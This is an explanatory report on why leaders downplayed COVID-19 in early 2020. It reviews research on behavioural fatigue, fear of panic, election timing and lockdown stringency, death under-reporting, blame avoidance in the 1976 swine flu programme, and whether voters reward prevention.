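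It was plausible that people would tire of restrictions. Oliver (2020), in *Separating behavioural science from the herd*, argued that people would eventually find a strict lockdown hard to follow. A worldwide study, summarised in The Living Library's *A worldwide assessment of COVID-19 pandemic-policy fatigue*, later found that people tired of physical distancing between March and December 2020, but not of wearing masks.

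But even if fatigue is real, it was a bad reason to wait. If people can put up with restrictions for only so long, a government should want a shorter lockdown, and Arnold's team estimated that locking down a week earlier would have roughly halved the length of the full lockdown.

Harvey leaves open whether officials believed in fatigue or invented it to justify a delay they wanted for other reasons. SAGE's minutes of 13 March suggest that they believed in it. SAGE wrote of long quarantines, "The evidence is not strong but the effect is intuitive." It was not yet publishing its minutes, and people inventing a pretext would be unlikely to record how weak it was. But Whitty had used the argument in public four days earlier, so his colleagues may have been reluctant to contradict him.

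In any case, the argument was about when to impose strict measures in March, so it gave no one a reason to be reassuring in February.

### The fear of panic

Trump told Woodward he had played down the virus to avoid a panic, and Johnson told his Cabinet he wanted to avoid unnecessary alarm. Sociologists have studied this fear since the 1950s. Enrico Quarantelli, a pioneer of the field, found that mass panic is rare in fires, floods and earthquakes. Survivors usually stay fairly calm and help each other, including strangers. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess later used the term "elite panic" partly for officials who hold back information because they expect the public to panic.

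Disaster researchers more often find that people react too little than too much. Harvey cites studies of hurricanes, wildfires and mudslides in which residents stopped obeying evacuation orders after several false alarms, and some of them died. Buying extra food before a lockdown is sensible for each household, even when it empties supermarket shelves, as it did in March 2020. Clear advice some weeks earlier would have spread the purchases out.

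Some theorists have tried to show that silence can be the better policy. *Complexity of Government response to Covid-19 pandemic* (2023) uses data from mainland China to model an epidemic together with the spread of information about it. It finds that a short-sighted government in Wuhan would have done best to block all information about the virus, good or bad. But the model assumes that poorly informed people panic and that their panic spreads infection. The result also relies on an estimate that transmission differs about 300-fold between people with different information, far more than panic could plausibly cause. Even in this model, governments that look further ahead should follow a very different strategy.

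Another weakness of the panic defence is that it does not explain why the two leaders did so little, though it may explain some of what they said. A leader who believed the warnings and kept quiet only to prevent panic would have had every reason to prepare quietly, by ordering tests and masks and working out how to close schools. Washington and Downing Street did little of this.

### When an informed government should tell the truth

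In *Informing the Public About a Pandemic* (2021), the management scholars de Véricourt, Gurkan and Wang worked out when a government that knows exactly how bad an epidemic is would gain by misleading the public.

In the model, an epidemic is either mild or severe, and people decide for themselves whether to stay at home. People who stay at home lose *c*, which is larger for some than for others. People who go out have an expected loss of *μ* × *P* × *κ*, where *μ* is how severe people believe the epidemic is, *P* is the share of people who go out, and *κ* is the loss from falling ill. People stay at home if *c* is the smaller loss.

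The government can influence them only through what it says about the epidemic. It wants to minimise

*λ* × (economic cost) + (1 − *λ*) × (health cost),

where the economic cost is the total of *c* for everyone who stays at home. The weight *λ* runs from 0, for a government that cares only about health, to 1, for a government that cares only about the economy.

If *λ*, the weight a government puts on health relative to the economy, is between 1/2 and 4/5, the government should tell the truth however harmful the illness is. It may gain by exaggerating the danger if *λ* is higher, or by downplaying it if *λ* is lower.

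But even a government with *λ* = 1 should tell the truth if the illness is harmful enough. Going out becomes safer as more people stay at home, so each increase in fear keeps fewer extra people in. When the illness is very harmful, a vague message keeps almost as many people at home as a severe warning would. The government then does better by admitting when an epidemic is severe, because people will believe it and go to work when it says an epidemic is mild.

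In an example with values from the paper's appendix, staying at home costs between 0 and 20, and the government cares only about the economy. It should say nothing if *κ* is below about 11, may gain by downplaying if *κ* is between 11 and 33, and should tell the truth if *κ* is higher. If *κ* is 20 and mild and severe epidemics are equally likely, the government does best by calling 38% of severe epidemics mild and reporting all the others truthfully. People know this, so after a reassuring message they still think there is a 28% chance that the epidemic is severe. The deception lowers the expected economic cost by only about 3% compared with always telling the truth.

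In the model, the gain from lying is small partly because the public is hard to fool. De Véricourt and colleagues assume that the government commits to a rule for what it will say before it knows how bad the epidemic is, and that everybody knows the rule. Real leaders make no such commitment, and in February 2020 few people knew how much to discount a president's reassurance. So a leader could probably have gained more by lying than in the model, at least until the hospitals filled up.

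The model also leaves out time. Hancock argues that while an epidemic is growing, delay increases both deaths and economic damage, and he calls belief in a trade-off between them "wishful thinking". If he is right, a far-sighted government that cared only about the economy would want people to take the virus seriously early.

In the model, governments also have more reason to downplay an epidemic when its economic impact is more unequal. *When to downplay the severity of COVID-19*, a summary from ESMT Berlin, the business school where two of the three scholars work, quotes Gurkan as saying that differing priorities caused some governments to downplay the risk. But the model shows only that they could have had a reason to, since it contains no data on what any government knew or said.

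### When a sincere belief is also a convenient one

In motivated reasoning, people look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence and stop looking once they find a comfortable answer, rather than simply deciding to believe what suits them.

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed this in 1992 by asking students to test their own saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency. The test strip never changed colour. Students who were told this meant they were ill waited longer for it to change, and were more likely to repeat the test, than students who were told it meant they were healthy.

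A small bias of this kind can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a leader first thinks a catastrophe is as likely as not, then receives three alarming reports and two reassuring ones. Each alarming report should multiply the odds by four, and each reassuring one should divide them by four. A fair-minded reader would end up with odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader who thinks the alarming reports are a little exaggerated might only double the odds for each one, while giving the reassuring reports full weight, and would end up with a 33% chance. That leader has read every report and is not lying, but will sound much like someone who is hiding the danger.

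Voters may produce the same result even if leaders read evidence without bias. If voters prefer promises to bad news, as Przeworski argues, they will tend to elect optimists, who can reassure the public sincerely.

Both Johnson and Trump seem to have applied uneven standards of proof. Johnson answered forecasts of mass deaths by recalling BSE and swine flu, but seems to have accepted that Britain was well prepared until he visited a laboratory around 1 March. Trump restricted travel from China in January, when little was known and the policy suited him. He then resisted restricting travel from Europe for more than a month, although the evidence was much stronger by the time he agreed. If he had simply misjudged the virus, he should have been harder to persuade in January than in March.

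But uneven standards of evidence don't always come from self-interest. Britain's scientists accepted behavioural fatigue on evidence they admitted was weak, while waiting for documented proof that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Both choices favoured delay, though the scientists didn't have to win elections. Hancock blames the wait for proof on the scientific method, which normally demands conclusive evidence before anyone changes a settled view. The ministers' self-interest may have affected only which advice they questioned. Governments often defer to experts partly to deflect responsibility, as The Conversation's *Coronavirus* points out, and deferring is especially easy when the experts recommend waiting.

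We can learn more by comparing people who had the same information but different interests. Vallance and Hancock were far more worried than Johnson in early February, and Fauci wanted restrictions on travel from Europe while Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, did not. These differences are only moderate evidence for motivated belief over plain error, because the people also differed in training and temperament. Better evidence would come from comparing many leaders who faced the same virus at the same time, some closer to an election than others.

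## Do governments restrict less when an election is near?

The pandemic began at arbitrary points in presidents' terms. Some were months away from an election, others had just won one, and some could not run again. *Electoral Concerns Reduce Restrictive Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2020) used these differences to compare 65 countries with term limits. It found that leaders who could run again imposed looser restrictions the closer they were to an election.

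Pulejo and Querubín (2021) reached the same conclusion in the version they published, under the same title, in the *Journal of Public Economics*. Its abstract is more specific about the scope, stating that the leaders headed presidential systems and wanted to avoid short-run economic costs, and that the evidence concerns the onset of the epidemic. The main estimate seems not to have changed, because Pulejo and Querubín still put it at 17 points when Méndez Beck interviewed them about the published paper for the *COVID-19 Governance Series*. The coefficients that follow are from the 2020 working paper.

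### How the comparison works

Pulejo and Querubín used Oxford University's stringency index, a daily score from 0 to 100 of how strict a government's COVID-19 measures were. The index averages nine indicators, such as school closures, workplace closures, stay-at-home orders and public information campaigns. For each country, they averaged the daily scores from the first known case to 29 May 2020. The mean across the 65 countries was 68.

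A country with an election coming up may differ from others for reasons unrelated to the leader's ambitions. Ministers are busy campaigning, for example, and officials have a vote to organise. But this is true whether or not the president can stand again, so presidents who have reached their term limit provide a useful comparison. Pulejo and Querubín estimated the equation

stringency = *α* + *β*₁ × *CanRun* + *β*₂ × *Proximity* + *β*₃ × (*CanRun* × *Proximity*) + error.

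*CanRun* is 1 if the leader is allowed to run again and 0 otherwise. *Proximity* is minus the number of years between the first case and the next scheduled election, so it is −3 if the first case came three years before the election and 0 if it came on election day. *β*₂ is the change in stringency for each year closer to the election when the leader cannot run, and *β*₃ is how much that change differs when the leader can.

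They estimated *β*₁ at −16.94, *β*₂ at 1.71 and *β*₃ at −5.44. If two leaders are equally far from an election and only one of them can run, the predicted gap between them is

−16.94 + 5.44 × (years to the vote).

| Years to the vote | Predicted stringency of a leader who can run, compared with one who can't |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16.9 points lower |
| 1 | 11.5 points lower |
| 2 | 6.1 points lower |
| 3 | 0.6 points lower |
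| 4 | 4.8 points higher |

The gap is 11.5 points one year before a vote, about what a government would lose by dropping one of the nine measures entirely. There is hardly any gap three years before a vote.

The 17-point figure is therefore the gap for an election on the day of the first case. Pulejo and Querubín describe it as an average and illustrate it by comparing Colombia, whose president could not run again and whose stringency averaged 76.5, with France, where Macron could run and stringency averaged 58.7. But both countries were due to elect a president in spring 2022, a little over two years after their first cases. For an election that far away, the equation predicts a gap of about 5 points, so most of the difference between Colombia and France must have other causes.

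They also describe the 5.44 loosely, as the fall in stringency for each year closer to the vote when the leader can run. By their own estimates, that fall is 5.44 − 1.71, or about 3.7 points. The remaining 1.71 reflects a slight rise in stringency near elections among leaders who could not run, an estimate too noisy to distinguish from no change.

All these numbers are uncertain because 65 countries is a small sample. The standard error on the 16.94 is 7.0, so the gap just before an election could plausibly be from 3 to 31 points. Pulejo and Querubín also say that electoral concerns explain up to 24% of the variation in stringency, but that is the highest figure from six regressions, and their main regression explains 13%.

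### Which restrictions were looser

The gap was largest for stay-at-home orders, limits on movement within the country and workplace closures. It was close to zero for school closures, cancelled public events and information campaigns. A leader worried about the economy would do roughly this, though school closures also hurt the economy by keeping parents away from work.

Leaders facing an election spent about as much on economic support as other leaders and tested about as widely, which counts against the idea that they were too distracted to respond. There is mild evidence that they did more contact tracing, perhaps because tracing could slow the virus without closing businesses.

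Information campaigns are the only part of the index that concerns what governments told the public. Presidents with an election ahead ran them as much as others did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that elections made governments conceal the danger, because a health ministry can put up posters about hand-washing while the president says the virus will disappear.

Pulejo and Querubín tested whether 48 other characteristics of the countries and their leaders, such as income, population density and ideology, could explain the result. Only the leader's margin of victory at the last election was related to the interaction between eligibility for re-election and proximity to the next election, and two or three such relationships would be expected by chance in 48 tests. The result also doesn't depend on any single country or on the choice of 29 May as the end date.

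Another version of the analysis compared countries on the day each had one known case per 100,000 people, which comes closer to measuring whether leaders acted early. One year before an election, the gap was about 11 points, almost the same as in the main version.

### What the 65 countries leave out

Prime ministers rarely have term limits, so nearly all the countries in the sample have presidential systems, and Britain, Japan and New Zealand are left out. The sample does include Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, whose presidents had little to fear from voters.

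The period is also poorly suited to studying the reassurances of early 2020. France found its first cases on 24 January, and only 37 of the 127 days from then to 29 May came before March. Countries that found their first case in March contribute no days from February. The averages therefore mostly show how strict lockdowns were and how soon governments eased them. A president who dismissed the virus in February but imposed a harsh lockdown in March would look cautious by this measure.

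Trump was a little over nine months from an election when officials found the first American case. For a president in that position, the equation predicts stringency about 13 points lower than for one who could not run again. But governors decided most American restrictions. Pulejo and Querubín got similar results after leaving out the United States, Brazil and four other countries where many restrictions were local, so the overall pattern does not depend on Trump or Bolsonaro, and we can't learn much about either of them from it.

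### Adding prime ministers

*Election Politics and Health Policy during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Murray, Parker and Wong, 2020) includes prime ministers and does not rely on term limits for its comparison. Of the 186 countries in its data, 23 had an election scheduled within six months of the first case. Those countries had stringency scores 14 to 17 points lower than countries voting 6 to 18 months after the first case. Countries with an election less than three months away scored 22 to 27 points lower than countries voting after 12 to 15 months.

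The way Murray and colleagues measured stringency probably exaggerates the effect, so their result supports Pulejo and Querubín less strongly than it appears to. They averaged most countries' scores over the six months after the first case, but stopped at election day if the vote came sooner, so as to count only policies that the incumbent controlled. Most governments did little at first, so a shorter period gives a lower average.

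Suppose a government scores 10 for the first six weeks and 80 from then on. Its average over 26 weeks is about 64. If the country votes after 12 weeks and scores are averaged only up to the vote, the same policy averages 45. The 19-point gap comes entirely from the shorter period, and it is as large as many of the differences Murray and colleagues found.

Some of the 23 elections also gave leaders little reason to fear losing office. South Korea's April vote was for parliament and could not remove the president, and the rulers of Syria and Belarus would not have let voters remove them.

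The two studies' results also differ for distant elections. In Pulejo and Querubín's equation, restrictions loosen steadily over the several years before a vote. Murray and colleagues found no reliable differences among countries whose elections were more than six months away.

### Following countries as the vote approached

*Elections and Policies* (Grechyna, 2023) followed 54 countries that held elections in the first year of the pandemic. It compared each country with itself in earlier and later weeks, which made unmeasured differences between countries less likely to distort the results. It also adjusted for the number of deaths and for worldwide trends in each calendar week.

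The stringency of restrictions was about 15 points higher 35 weeks before an election than in the week before it, 10 points higher 25 weeks before, and 5 points higher 5 weeks before. Grechyna assigned the same election dates to 54 similar countries that had not held elections, and found no such decline.

A steady decline is hard to measure this way, because as a country gets closer to its election, it also gets further into the pandemic. Every country in the sample was about to hold an election, so if governments everywhere were easing restrictions during 2020, it is hard to tell how much of the easing was due to elections. A second test handles this better by adding countries that held no election, for a total of 178.

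In that test, stringency in poorer countries was 0.42 points higher for every week further from the election, again about 15 points over 35 weeks. In richer countries it essentially didn't change. Restrictions also eased more before elections in less democratic countries and in countries where fewer people said others could be trusted.

This makes it harder to apply the result to the United States, France or Japan. It also allows a more charitable explanation: governments that lifted strict lockdowns before an election may have been correcting a mistake that voters disliked. Poorer countries tend to have younger populations, who are less likely to die of COVID-19, and many of their workers cannot earn anything at home, so strict lockdowns may have suited these countries badly.

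Some governments appeared more clearly to put the election first. Poland lifted most of its restrictions in the weeks before its presidential election on 28 June 2020, although infections had not fallen much, according to *Balancing public health and civil liberties in times of pandemic*. Three weeks before Georgia's parliamentary election in October 2020, the prime minister said that "the political process comes first", as quoted in *The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia*.

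Elections may also have affected how governments spent money. Pulejo and Querubín found no clear effect on the strength of economic support, and neither did Grechyna. But Lokshin, Rodriguez‐Ferrari and Torre (2024), in *Electoral cycles and public spending during the pandemic*, found that among 154 countries, those closer to an election gave a larger share of their social protection budgets to social assistance and income protection, and a smaller share to schemes for keeping workers in their jobs. Voters presumably notice a payment into their own bank account more easily than a subsidy to their employer.

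### American governors mostly followed their party

Pulejo and Querubín recommended studying regions within a single country, where laws, culture and the state of the epidemic vary less. Several economists and political scientists have done so by comparing American governors, and they have not found the same pattern.

*The Political Economy of Early COVID-19 Interventions in US States* (Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt, 2022) found that governors seeking re-election in 2020 or 2021 kept their lockdowns for about 15 days longer than other governors did, after allowing for the governor's party, the state's vote for Trump in 2016, hospital capacity and other differences. Those seeking re-election were no more or less likely to impose a lockdown in the first place. The study covered the 50 states, Washington, DC and Puerto Rico from March to June 2020, and counted a lockdown as any period when people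 had to stay at home or non-essential businesses had to close. Forty-five of these places had a lockdown, lasting 52 days on average.

Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt also report that these governors' restrictions were more stringent, but this partly repeats the finding about lockdown length. They added up the daily stringency scores over the whole lockdown, so a longer lockdown gets a higher total even if it was no stricter on any day.

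In *The Political Economy of Early COVID-19 Interventions in U.S. States*, a published comment on the study, Lee (2022) objected that the re-election result rests on very few governors. Only about ten of those who imposed lockdowns were seeking re-election so soon, and they seem to have included the governor of Puerto Rico, whose 93-day lockdown was the longest. With so few cases, one unusual place can shift the average by several days.

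Baccini and Brodeur (2020), in *Explaining Governors' Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic in the United States*, also found that electoral incentives were associated with stricter measures. Governors without term limits were about 40% more likely to issue stay-at-home orders than governors with them. This comparison does not use the date of the next election, so it can't show whether governors changed their behaviour as an election approached.

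Murray and colleagues compared the 50 states and found that the 11 electing a governor in November 2020 had stringency scores only 2 or 3 points lower than the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. They averaged stringency over six months and did not separate governors running again from those retiring, which may be why they did not find the longer lockdowns that Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt found.

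The governor's party mattered much more consistently. Republican governors had stringency scores nearly 6 points lower in Murray and colleagues' data, and their lockdowns were about 13 days shorter in Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt's. All seven states without a lockdown had Republican governors. Baccini and Brodeur found that Democratic governors were over 50% more likely to issue stay-at-home orders.

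### Has later research confirmed the result?

Work since 2024 has mostly narrowed Pulejo and Querubín's finding, though none of it repeats their regression on the same countries. Grechyna (2024), in *Elections and policies*, extended their study to elections from 2020 to 2022 and found that governments eased restrictions before elections only in the first half of that period. Even then, whether they did so depended on the country's income, its level of democracy and how competitive its politics were.

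The easing affected workplace closures, as Pulejo and Querubín would expect, but also limits on gatherings and public events. They had found almost no effect on public events. Grechyna suggests that governments relaxed the restrictions that affected voters most directly, including those that annoyed voters without doing much economic damage.

*Political determinants of COVID-19 restrictions and vaccine rollouts* (Arija Prieto, Antonini and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect in the regions of Italy and Spain between June 2020 and July 2021. Regional leaders who could run for re-election were 5.8% more likely to tighten restrictions than those who had reached a term limit. The comparison resembles Pulejo and Querubín's, but it covers a later period and richer democracies that had already been through a severe first wave.

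There is reasonably good evidence that national governments in poorer countries tended to restrict less during 2020 when an election was near. The evidence on regional governments in rich countries is contradictory. *Lockdown policies*, a literature review by Ginter, concludes that governments facing elections tended to restrict less, which is now too general.

### Why an election could push either way

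A leader's willingness to impose a lockdown before an election depends largely on what they expect it to have achieved by polling day. In a simple model by Murray and colleagues, voters care only about economic output at the time of the election. Output falls both when people are ill and when the government restricts business. A lockdown does its economic damage at once, but the benefit of having fewer people ill comes later. A leader therefore prefers to do nothing if the election is within weeks, but prefers to restrict business if the election would fall near the peak of an uncontrolled epidemic.

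In the model, a lockdown only delays the epidemic. But early restrictions can also help the economy later, as Lee points out, so a governor who wanted a healthy economy by November might have chosen a longer lockdown in April. Two leaders with the same electoral motive could then choose opposite policies if they disagreed about epidemiology.

Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt think the governors were trying to look competent. Lee doubts this, because voters in some Republican states may have thought a competent governor would keep businesses open. Voters also may not reward good management of an epidemic at all. Acharya, Gerring and Reeves (2021) ran a survey experiment three weeks before the 2020 American election and found that support for the incumbent was the same whichever version of the survey people saw (*Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant*).

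Leaders also care which voters they might lose. Selectorate theory holds that leaders choose policies to keep the coalition that holds them in power. In a pandemic, it predicts that policy will suit the coalition's most pivotal members, who may be its smallest group. For example, a president might have mostly pensioners as supporters but lose office without the support of a few restaurant owners. If the pensioners would support the president anyway, the president may keep restaurants open even though most supporters would be safer with them closed. This could help explain why party predicted American restrictions better than election dates did, since Republican and Democratic governors depended on different groups of supporters.

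### Did governments with an election ahead hide deaths?

Studies of death counts give more direct evidence about honesty, because they compare what governments said with what happened. They usually estimate excess deaths (deaths above the normal number for the time of year or for recent years) and subtract the COVID-19 deaths the government reported. A large remainder suggests under-reporting, though it can also mean the country had too few doctors to identify the cause of death.

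*Elections and (mis)reporting of COVID-19 mortality* (Kpeli, Schulze and Zakharov, 2024) examines unreported deaths in 94 countries in 2020. The 24 countries with a presidential election in 2021 or 2022 reported more accurately than the others, although the researchers had expected that governments might hide deaths before a vote. Unreported deaths in those 24 countries were lower by about 1.9% of a normal year's deaths, after allowing for income, the number of doctors and other differences. Only relatively democratic countries showed the effect, and parliamentary elections made no difference.

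This seems to contradict *On the Manipulation of Information by Governments*, which found more misreporting in countries holding elections. But Kpeli and colleagues left out every country that voted during 2020, so there was time for any government in their sample to be found out before it faced voters. A government facing an election in a few weeks may expect the truth to emerge too late to matter. Kpeli and colleagues also cite a study by Kofanov and others, which found that Russian regions' manipulation of death figures was linked to approaching elections for governor. Russian officials may have worried less about exposure because voters had little power to punish them.

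Kpeli and colleagues suggest that democratic leaders reported honestly because they feared losing the public's trust. In a Gallup poll from late 2020, people in democracies with more under-reporting trusted their governments less, but there was no such relationship in autocracies. The poll can't show whether the under-reporting or the distrust came first, and distrusted governments may have had more to hide. If Kpeli and colleagues are right, an election a year or two away could make a democratic leader more honest about an epidemic, even if it also made the leader more reluctant to close businesses.

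## Are leaders blamed more for acting too early than for acting too late?

A leader who takes an expensive precaution before a threat is certain can expect some blame. If the threat turns out to be small, critics will call the precaution a waste. If the threat was real and the precaution worked, people will remember the expense but may never learn how much harm it prevented. A leader who waits faces blame only if the threat was real. Waiting can therefore be safer for the leader even if voters are much angrier about late action than about false alarms.

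### A model of expected blame

Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real. Let *F* be the blame for a false alarm, *L* the blame for acting late against a real threat, and *E* the blame for the costs of acting early against a real threat, when nobody can see the harm that the leader averted. The leader's expected blame is

(1 − *p*) × *F* + *p* × *E* for acting early, and

*p* × *L* for waiting.

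A leader who wants as little blame as possible therefore acts early only if

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L* − *E*).

This assumes that *L* is greater than *E*. If it isn't, waiting is always safer.

Suppose, for illustration, that *F* is 4, *L* is 10 and *E* is 3. The threshold is then 4/11, or 36%, so the leader would ignore a one-in-three chance of disaster even though acting too late brings two and a half times as much blame as a false alarm.

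Society's threshold for acting can be far lower than the leader's. An action that costs 5 and prevents a harm of 100 is worth taking if the chance of that harm is above 5%. If the chance is 20%, acting early saves society 15 on average, but the leader can expect 3.8 units of blame for acting and only 2 for waiting.

| Situation | *F* | *L* | *E* | The leader acts early if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
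| Starting numbers | 4 | 10 | 3 | 36% |
| Other governments are late too, and share the blame | 4 | 6 | 3 | 57% |
| The public can't tell a success from a false alarm | 4 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| The public forgives the costs of a success | 4 | 10 | 0 | 29% |

Acting late is safer for a leader when neighbours are late too, because the leader can point to others who made the same mistake. In the bottom row, even if voters never complained about precautions that worked, the leader's threshold would still be almost six times society's because of the blame for false alarms. Starting from the top row, *F* would have to fall from 4 to just under 0.4, or *L* would have to rise to 79, to bring the threshold down to 5%.

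The model leaves out everything else a leader might care about, including other people's lives. It also assumes that false alarms bring serious blame and that successful prevention brings little credit. Two influenza scares are a good test of the first assumption.

### Ford and the swine flu of 1976

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, caught a flu virus that seemed related to the one that had killed about half a million Americans in 1918. One soldier died, 12 others fell ill, and up to 500 may have caught the virus. Officials found no sign of it spreading outside the camp. In March President Gerald Ford announced that the government would try to vaccinate the whole population before winter.

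The best account of that decision is *The Swine Flu Affair*, by Neustadt and Fineberg, who interviewed most of the officials involved. The next administration's health secretary commissioned the study. The outside experts who advised the CDC thought a pandemic was possible, and most privately put the chance between 2% and 20%. They did not argue about these numbers at their meeting or pass them on to Ford.

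Officials saw the problem much as the model describes it. A CDC staff member called it a "no-win situation". If a pandemic came, millions would be angry that they couldn't get a vaccine in time, and if it didn't, they would accuse the agency of "crying wolf". John Seal, an official at the National Institutes of Health, recalled a warning that he or a colleague had given the CDC's director, David Sencer. If people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, they said, the public would conclude that officials had done nothing. David Mathews, the health secretary, thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that its probability had seemed too low to bother with.

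With the illustrative numbers above, a leader who put the chance at 10% would wait. Acting would be the safer choice only if *L* were above 39, nearly ten times the blame for a false alarm. Ford's officials may have thought the difference was that large. Sencer had written a memo recommending mass vaccination, and one participant in the discussions with Ford called it "a gun to our head", because it would leak if the president rejected it. A written warning makes acting late more dangerous for a leader, who can no longer say that nobody saw the threat coming.

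Ford later gave a simpler explanation. He said he would "always rather be ahead of the curve than behind it", and Neustadt and Fineberg accept that he wanted to protect public health. He was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination at the time, and his advisers told him he had nothing to gain politically. This is a clear case of a president acting early in an election year, even though the odds of a pandemic were low.

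The decision was also more reasonable than its reputation suggests. The experts' odds were for the virus spreading at all, and few of them expected it to be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that a 2% chance of spread combined with a 2% chance of such severity is very small. It comes to 1 in 2,500. But Mathews had projected a million American deaths from a repeat of 1918, so even those odds imply 400 expected deaths. The programme cost $135 million, or about $340,000 for each of those deaths if the vaccine prevented them all. At a 20% chance of spread, the cost falls to $34,000. (Mathews himself ignored the odds, and told the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976".)

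Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, describe how manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits, which made people suspect that it was unsafe. Soon after vaccinations began in October, three elderly people died after being vaccinated at the same clinic, though investigators found no link to the vaccine. Doctors then noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. On 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people in ten weeks against a virus that had not spread, officials stopped the programme. Four days later, a New York Times article called it the "Swine Flu Fiasco", and in February the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, dismissed Sencer.

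The swine flu affair is weaker evidence than it seems that false alarms hurt leaders politically. Ford did lose the election, but on 2 November, six weeks before officials stopped the vaccinations. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the affair had made little impression on the general public. The people who remembered it as a disaster were mostly doctors, journalists, members of Congress and the officials themselves, some of whom still became upset when discussing it more than a year later. A leader's fear of false alarms may therefore come less from voters than from the people the leader reads and works with.

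Much of the blame was also for injuries rather than wasted money. To limit that risk, Russell Alexander, one of the outside experts, had suggested that the government make the vaccine but consider holding it back until the virus spread. Sencer's staff had already rejected this, because a vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travellers could carry flu across the country faster than that. They may have been right, but Sencer's memo then presented manufacture and mass vaccination as one decision, "go or no go". Neustadt and Fineberg list deciding more than necessary among the programme's main failings. Stockpiling the vaccine would have saved little money, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the $134 million that Sencer first requested. But because the virus never spread, nobody would have been vaccinated, so the vaccine would have caused no injuries.

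Sencer and Millar still thought in 2006 that it was better to overreact than to underreact when lives were at stake. They were defending their own decision, since Millar had run the vaccination programme, but Sencer held this view even after losing his job over it.

### France's unused vaccines

The next swine flu, in 2009, did become a pandemic, but a mild one. Przeworski's figure for the cost of France's largely unused vaccines may be too high, because the government cancelled about half of its order in January 2010. Bachelot-Narquin, the health minister, faced criticism, and members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger.

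Bachelot-Narquin's treatment was unpleasant, but she stayed in the government until 2012 and returned as culture minister in July 2020. The French ministers whom critics accused of reacting too slowly to COVID-19 faced a criminal investigation. The comparison is imperfect because COVID-19 killed far more people, but it suggests that *L* is larger than *F* in France too.

Blame for a false alarm can also change what later ministers do. The attacks on Bachelot-Narquin may be one reason France's stock of masks later shrank, since no minister would want to repeat her experience. But masks expire and governments like to save money, so the stock might have shrunk anyway.

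False alarms can affect *p* as well as *F*. Johnson, for example, treated swine flu as a reason to doubt the forecasts. Either effect would make a leader slower to act, but the remedies differ, because a leader who doubts the forecasts needs better evidence and one who fears blame needs political cover.

### Do voters reward prevention?

In 1976 there was no pandemic to prevent. But when a danger is real, successful prevention can make it look exaggerated, because the harm never appears. This is called the **preparedness paradox**. If voters can't tell a success from a false alarm, they will blame a leader equally for both, and *E* will be as large as *F*.

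The best-known evidence that voters undervalue prevention concerns natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in most of the country's 3,141 counties. For each county, they added up what the federal government had spent in the three years before the election on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and on preparedness, such as flood defences. They then tested whether the president's party did better where it had spent more. Their main regression was

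vote share = county effect + year effect + *β*₁ × damage + *β*₂ × relief + *β*₃ × preparedness + *β*₄ × previous vote share + error.

The county effects account for places that always lean towards one party or often have disasters, and the year effects account for national conditions such as the state of the economy. Damage and spending are measured as logarithms of dollars per person, so that a few very large payments don't dominate the result.

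Relief spending won votes. In a version of the model that also allowed for earlier preparedness spending, the coefficient on relief, *β*₂, was 0.454, with a standard error of 0.133. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would increase the president's share of the county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote (*β*₃ = −0.136).

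Yet preparedness was by far the better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years, and about $15 in total. The government still spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters do not reward disaster preparation, including the one behind the preparedness paradox, which is that nobody can observe how bad a disaster would have been without the preparations. They could not test this directly, but they found evidence against some other explanations. Voters did not reward projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so the problem is probably not just that a later president gets the credit. Voters also did not respond more to larger projects or to spending in the year before the election.

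Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not collective relief, such as money for clearing debris. Hardly any preparedness spending goes to individuals, so voters may have failed to reward it because it didn't come as cheques, rather than because they dislike prevention. Preparedness spending was also too small for many voters to have noticed. Before the 2000 election, it came to $1.59 per person over three years, compared with $34.50 for relief.

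Disasters can make voters care about prevention for a while. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of the city's residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern, though the questions differed slightly, which probably exaggerates the fall. Katrina also shows how much a visible failure can hurt the party in power. The government spent more than $94.8 billion on relief for the Gulf Coast, but the Republicans still lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the slow rescue, though the Iraq war and the financial crisis must have mattered too.

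Early in the pandemic, Malhotra applied these findings to COVID-19 in an article for Good Authority. He argued that politicians often do best by putting off prevention, but acknowledged that a failure as large as Katrina or a pandemic could still hurt them.

### Could rational voters punish prevention?

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but voters might fail to reward prevention even if they think clearly about the future. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models voters who know that politicians spend less on preventing disasters than they should, yet re-elect them at very high rates. These voters would even punish a politician who spent more, because they can't see politicians' motives. A politician who wants to build a large flood barrier may care about floods, or may want to steer money to friends in the construction business.

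A simplified example, invented for this report, shows how this could work. Suppose that two politicians out of ten are corrupt and always spend heavily on flood defences. The other eight are honest, and four of them spend heavily because they see a good reason to. A third of the six heavy spenders are then corrupt, while all four light spenders are honest, so voters reasonably prefer the light spenders. Once honest politicians realise this, some will spend less to avoid suspicion. If only one of them still spends heavily, two-thirds of the heavy spenders are corrupt, and voters have even more reason to distrust them. The town then floods because it spent too little on defences, even though most of its politicians are honest and its voters judged them reasonably.

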